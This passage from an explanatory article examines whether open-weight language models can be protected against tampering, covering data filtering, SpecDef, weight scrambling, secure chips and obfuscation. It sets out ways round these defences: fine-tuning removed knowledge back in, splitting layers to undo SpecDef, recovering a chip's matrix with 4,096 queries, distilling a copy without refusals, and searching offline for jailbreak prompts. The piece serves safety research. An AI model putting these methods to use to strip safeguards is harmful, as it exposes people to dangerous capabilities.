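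The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered model on tests of the targeted subjects and about the same on other tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning the material, and the researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a competing defense that the developer adds after training.

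O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors and used only 0.06% as much text as the original training. They think suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. Creating WMDP and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000, and WMDP covers only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

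Another test was less encouraging. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned the strictly filtered model until it scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. With their most effective settings, this took about 126 steps. A TAR model took about 66 steps with the same settings, and an unprotected Llama model took 10.

The two teams used different versions of the test, so this result doesn't directly contradict the figure of 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology questions, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version in which the model doesn't see the choices together. In the test by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model scored 41% before the attack, well above chance, so part of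 its later gain may also have come from shortcuts. Even so, their result is a good reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a minimum for every attacker.

### Removing and concealing

Refusal training is like adding a line to the free photo editor that blocks the noise filter, while filtering the training data is like building an edition that never contained the noise filter. None of these experiments tested this analogy. If the two editions behave identically on every input, iO makes the blocked edition as safe as the one without the noise filter. Without iO, the developer has to build the edition without it, which for a language model means training it again on different data.

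Removal protects less in a language model than it does in the analogy. The noise filter took years to develop, so an attacker who had to create it from scratch would gain nothing from the free edition. But much of a language model's knowledge comes from text that other people can also find. The filtered model can already process language, so an attacker with enough of that text can restore the missing knowledge by training the model on it.

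Removal is even less useful for stopping a model from complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests. They tested another team's models, trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. A developer can't withhold compliance by leaving it out, because an attacker can add it, just as they could write the save routine missing from a trial version of a program.

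A filtered model can also use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models questions about biology papers and included each paper's abstract in the prompt, the models did well. Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's processing of chosen subjects, prevented this, but no defense they tried held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. They note that someone who can find a document for the model could also read it themselves, so the model may add little in such cases.

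### Can anyone prove that retraining is slow?

The experiments show only how particular attacks performed. A proof could cover more attacks, and Rosati and colleagues prove a result about how large each step can be in a common training method.

Suppose training has to correct two errors, and the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, curves a million times more steeply along the second than along the first. A large step would overshoot the second error and make it worse. A step small enough to avoid this might remove only a millionth of what remains of the first error, so halving the first error would take about 700,000 steps.

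Rosati and colleagues deliberately create such steep directions. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies some of the numbers passing through a layer by a large factor and adds another layer that divides them by the same factor. The model's answers stay almost exactly the same, but ordinary fine-tuning becomes extremely slow or makes the model stop working. In their tests, a strong enough version of SpecDef blocked ordinary fine-tuning at every speed they tried, including on a model with 20 billion parameters. It also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

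The theory assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning its slope can't change arbitrarily fast, and that the attacker uses a standard training method. It excludes attackers who have the resources to train a new model from scratch or to train one on the protected model's outputs. The formulas give the number of steps after which a method is guaranteed to succeed, so a particular attack could succeed sooner.

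The attacker can also edit the model before training it. Rosati and colleagues note that an attacker could merge SpecDef's paired layers back together, and they prove that hiding the pairs better wouldn't be enough. If a layer multiplies by a million, an attacker who knows the method can replace it with three layers that each multiply by 100. The model's outputs stay the same, but training becomes much easier. In general, splitting each layer into k layers reduces a factor M to its k-th root.

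This takes the attacker surprisingly little extra computation, because the model's size grows only in proportion to k. In one experiment, SpecDef used a factor of 10 million in every layer of a model with 360 million parameters. The attacker had to make the protected model about ten times larger, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that every method in a broad class has this weakness. If the inputs have limited size and the other parts of the network can't amplify numbers too much, changing the weight matrices is the only way for the developer to make the loss arbitrarily steep, and the attacker can reverse the effect by changing those matrices too. They conclude that slowing training can help prevent accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing the refusals, but can't provide security against a skilled attacker.

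Their result doesn't rule out defenses of other kinds. A useful guarantee would have to mean that every way of changing the weights into those of an unrestricted model takes substantial resources, including ways nobody has thought of. The guaranteed minimum couldn't exceed the resources needed to train a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker could do that without the published weights.

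### Scrambled weights and locked chips

SpecDef rewrites the weights without changing what the model computes. Other ways of scrambling them have a similar problem. For example, a developer could shuffle the neurons in a layer, along with their connections. There are more than 10^13,000 ways to arrange 4,096 neurons, so the weights might look quite different from the original. But fine-tuning works equally well for every arrangement, because the effect of changing a weight doesn't depend on where it is stored.

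The developer could instead scramble the weights so that the model works only for someone with a key. But a restriction is meant to bind people who are allowed to use the model, who would have the key. If they unscramble the weights on their own computers, they can fine-tune them as before.

A tamper-proof chip could hold the key, or a few layers of the model, and do part of the calculation. How much this helps depends on which part. Suppose the chip multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a secret matrix. The holder can submit a list with a 1 in the first place and zeros everywhere else, which gives them the first column of the matrix. By moving the 1 to each position in turn, they can learn the whole matrix in 4,096 queries. Having the chip refuse unusual lists may not prevent this, because any 4,096 lists will work as long as none is a weighted sum of the others, and ordinary use of the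 model may supply them.

If the part of the model inside the chip were more complicated, it would be harder to recover exactly, but the attacker could still record its inputs and outputs and train a replacement. The attacker can also edit whatever runs outside the chip, and so could leave the chip alone and fine-tune the layers that come after it.

Running the whole model inside the chip would prevent this, at least while nobody opens the chip. The holder would have only black-box access, much as with a server, but the developer would have to supply hardware powerful enough to run the model. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future research look at hardware attestation, in which a device proves what software it is running, and at functional encryption as possible routes to a guarantee. They don't test either one.

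### A perfectly obfuscated model

The 2001 theorem doesn't rule out perfectly obfuscating one particular language model, so that the code reveals nothing beyond the model's answers. An attacker couldn't fine-tune a model obfuscated this way, because they couldn't find any weights whose effects they could calculate. Defenses that fail under fine-tuning, such as circuit breaking, might then last much longer. Honest users couldn't fine-tune the model either, so they would lose one of the main benefits of open weights.

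iO might achieve the same if the refusals had no exceptions. A fact that no input could make the model reveal would then be as safe as the disabled noise filter, under the same conditions. But if even one strange prompt gets the fact out, every program with the same answers has to contain it in some form. iO would then leave the prompt working, and so would perfect VBB obfuscation.

The holder can search for such a prompt without anyone noticing. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 gets past the refusals. If a service blocked each account after 20 refused requests, an account would have about a 0.02% chance of success. On the holder's own computer, a program that tries one prompt per second would need about 28 hours on average. Obfuscation would still make the search harder, because the holder could no longer use the model's internal calculations to choose the next attempt.

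As with a backdoored model, the holder could also train a new network to imitate the model's answers. The copy would have ordinary weights that the holder could fine-tune, and it needn't learn the refusals, because the holder can leave them out of the training data. But it also wouldn't learn facts that the original never reveals. The holder would then be in roughly the same position as someone attacking a filtered model, with a capable model that still has to be taught the missing knowledge. If the restriction only makes the original unwilling to help, and its ordinary answers contain the knowledge, the copy may need very little further training.

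Making a good copy could take a lot of answers and computing power. A company that runs a model on its own servers might notice a customer who asks millions of unusual questions, but the maker of a downloaded model wouldn't see any of those questions.

### Purposes are not inputs

A disabled noise filter is easy to define, because the program must never apply it to a photo, but restrictions on language models often concern what the user intends. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner ask, in the same words, what dose of a medicine is dangerous. A program that receives only those words can't answer one and refuse the other. It could ask about their jobs, but the poisoner can claim to be a nurse. With a downloaded model, the poisoner can also try different stories until one works.

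Obfuscation can't give a program information it lacks about a user's purpose, because it preserves what the program computes. The developer could make the program require a signed certificate from a hospital, and perfect obfuscation would prevent anyone holding the program from deleting that check. The restriction would then depend on how carefully the hospital issues certificates and on whether nurses share them.

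Even a restriction on the subject of a request can be hard to state exactly. The developer may want a model that explains how vaccines work but doesn't help anyone make a virus more dangerous, and both tasks draw on some of the same biology. If the developer removes too much, the model may give garbled answers, as the TAR model did. Removing too little leaves knowledge that a user can piece together from permitted answers, like the eleventh salary in the payroll example.

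The proof for the photo editor requires an exact list of what the disabled edition does on every input. Nobody has written such a list for a restriction such as "Don't help with weapons". The developer instead trains the model on examples, and the model's behavior on other requests depends on how it generalizes from them. Perfect obfuscation would preserve that behavior, including the model's mistakes.
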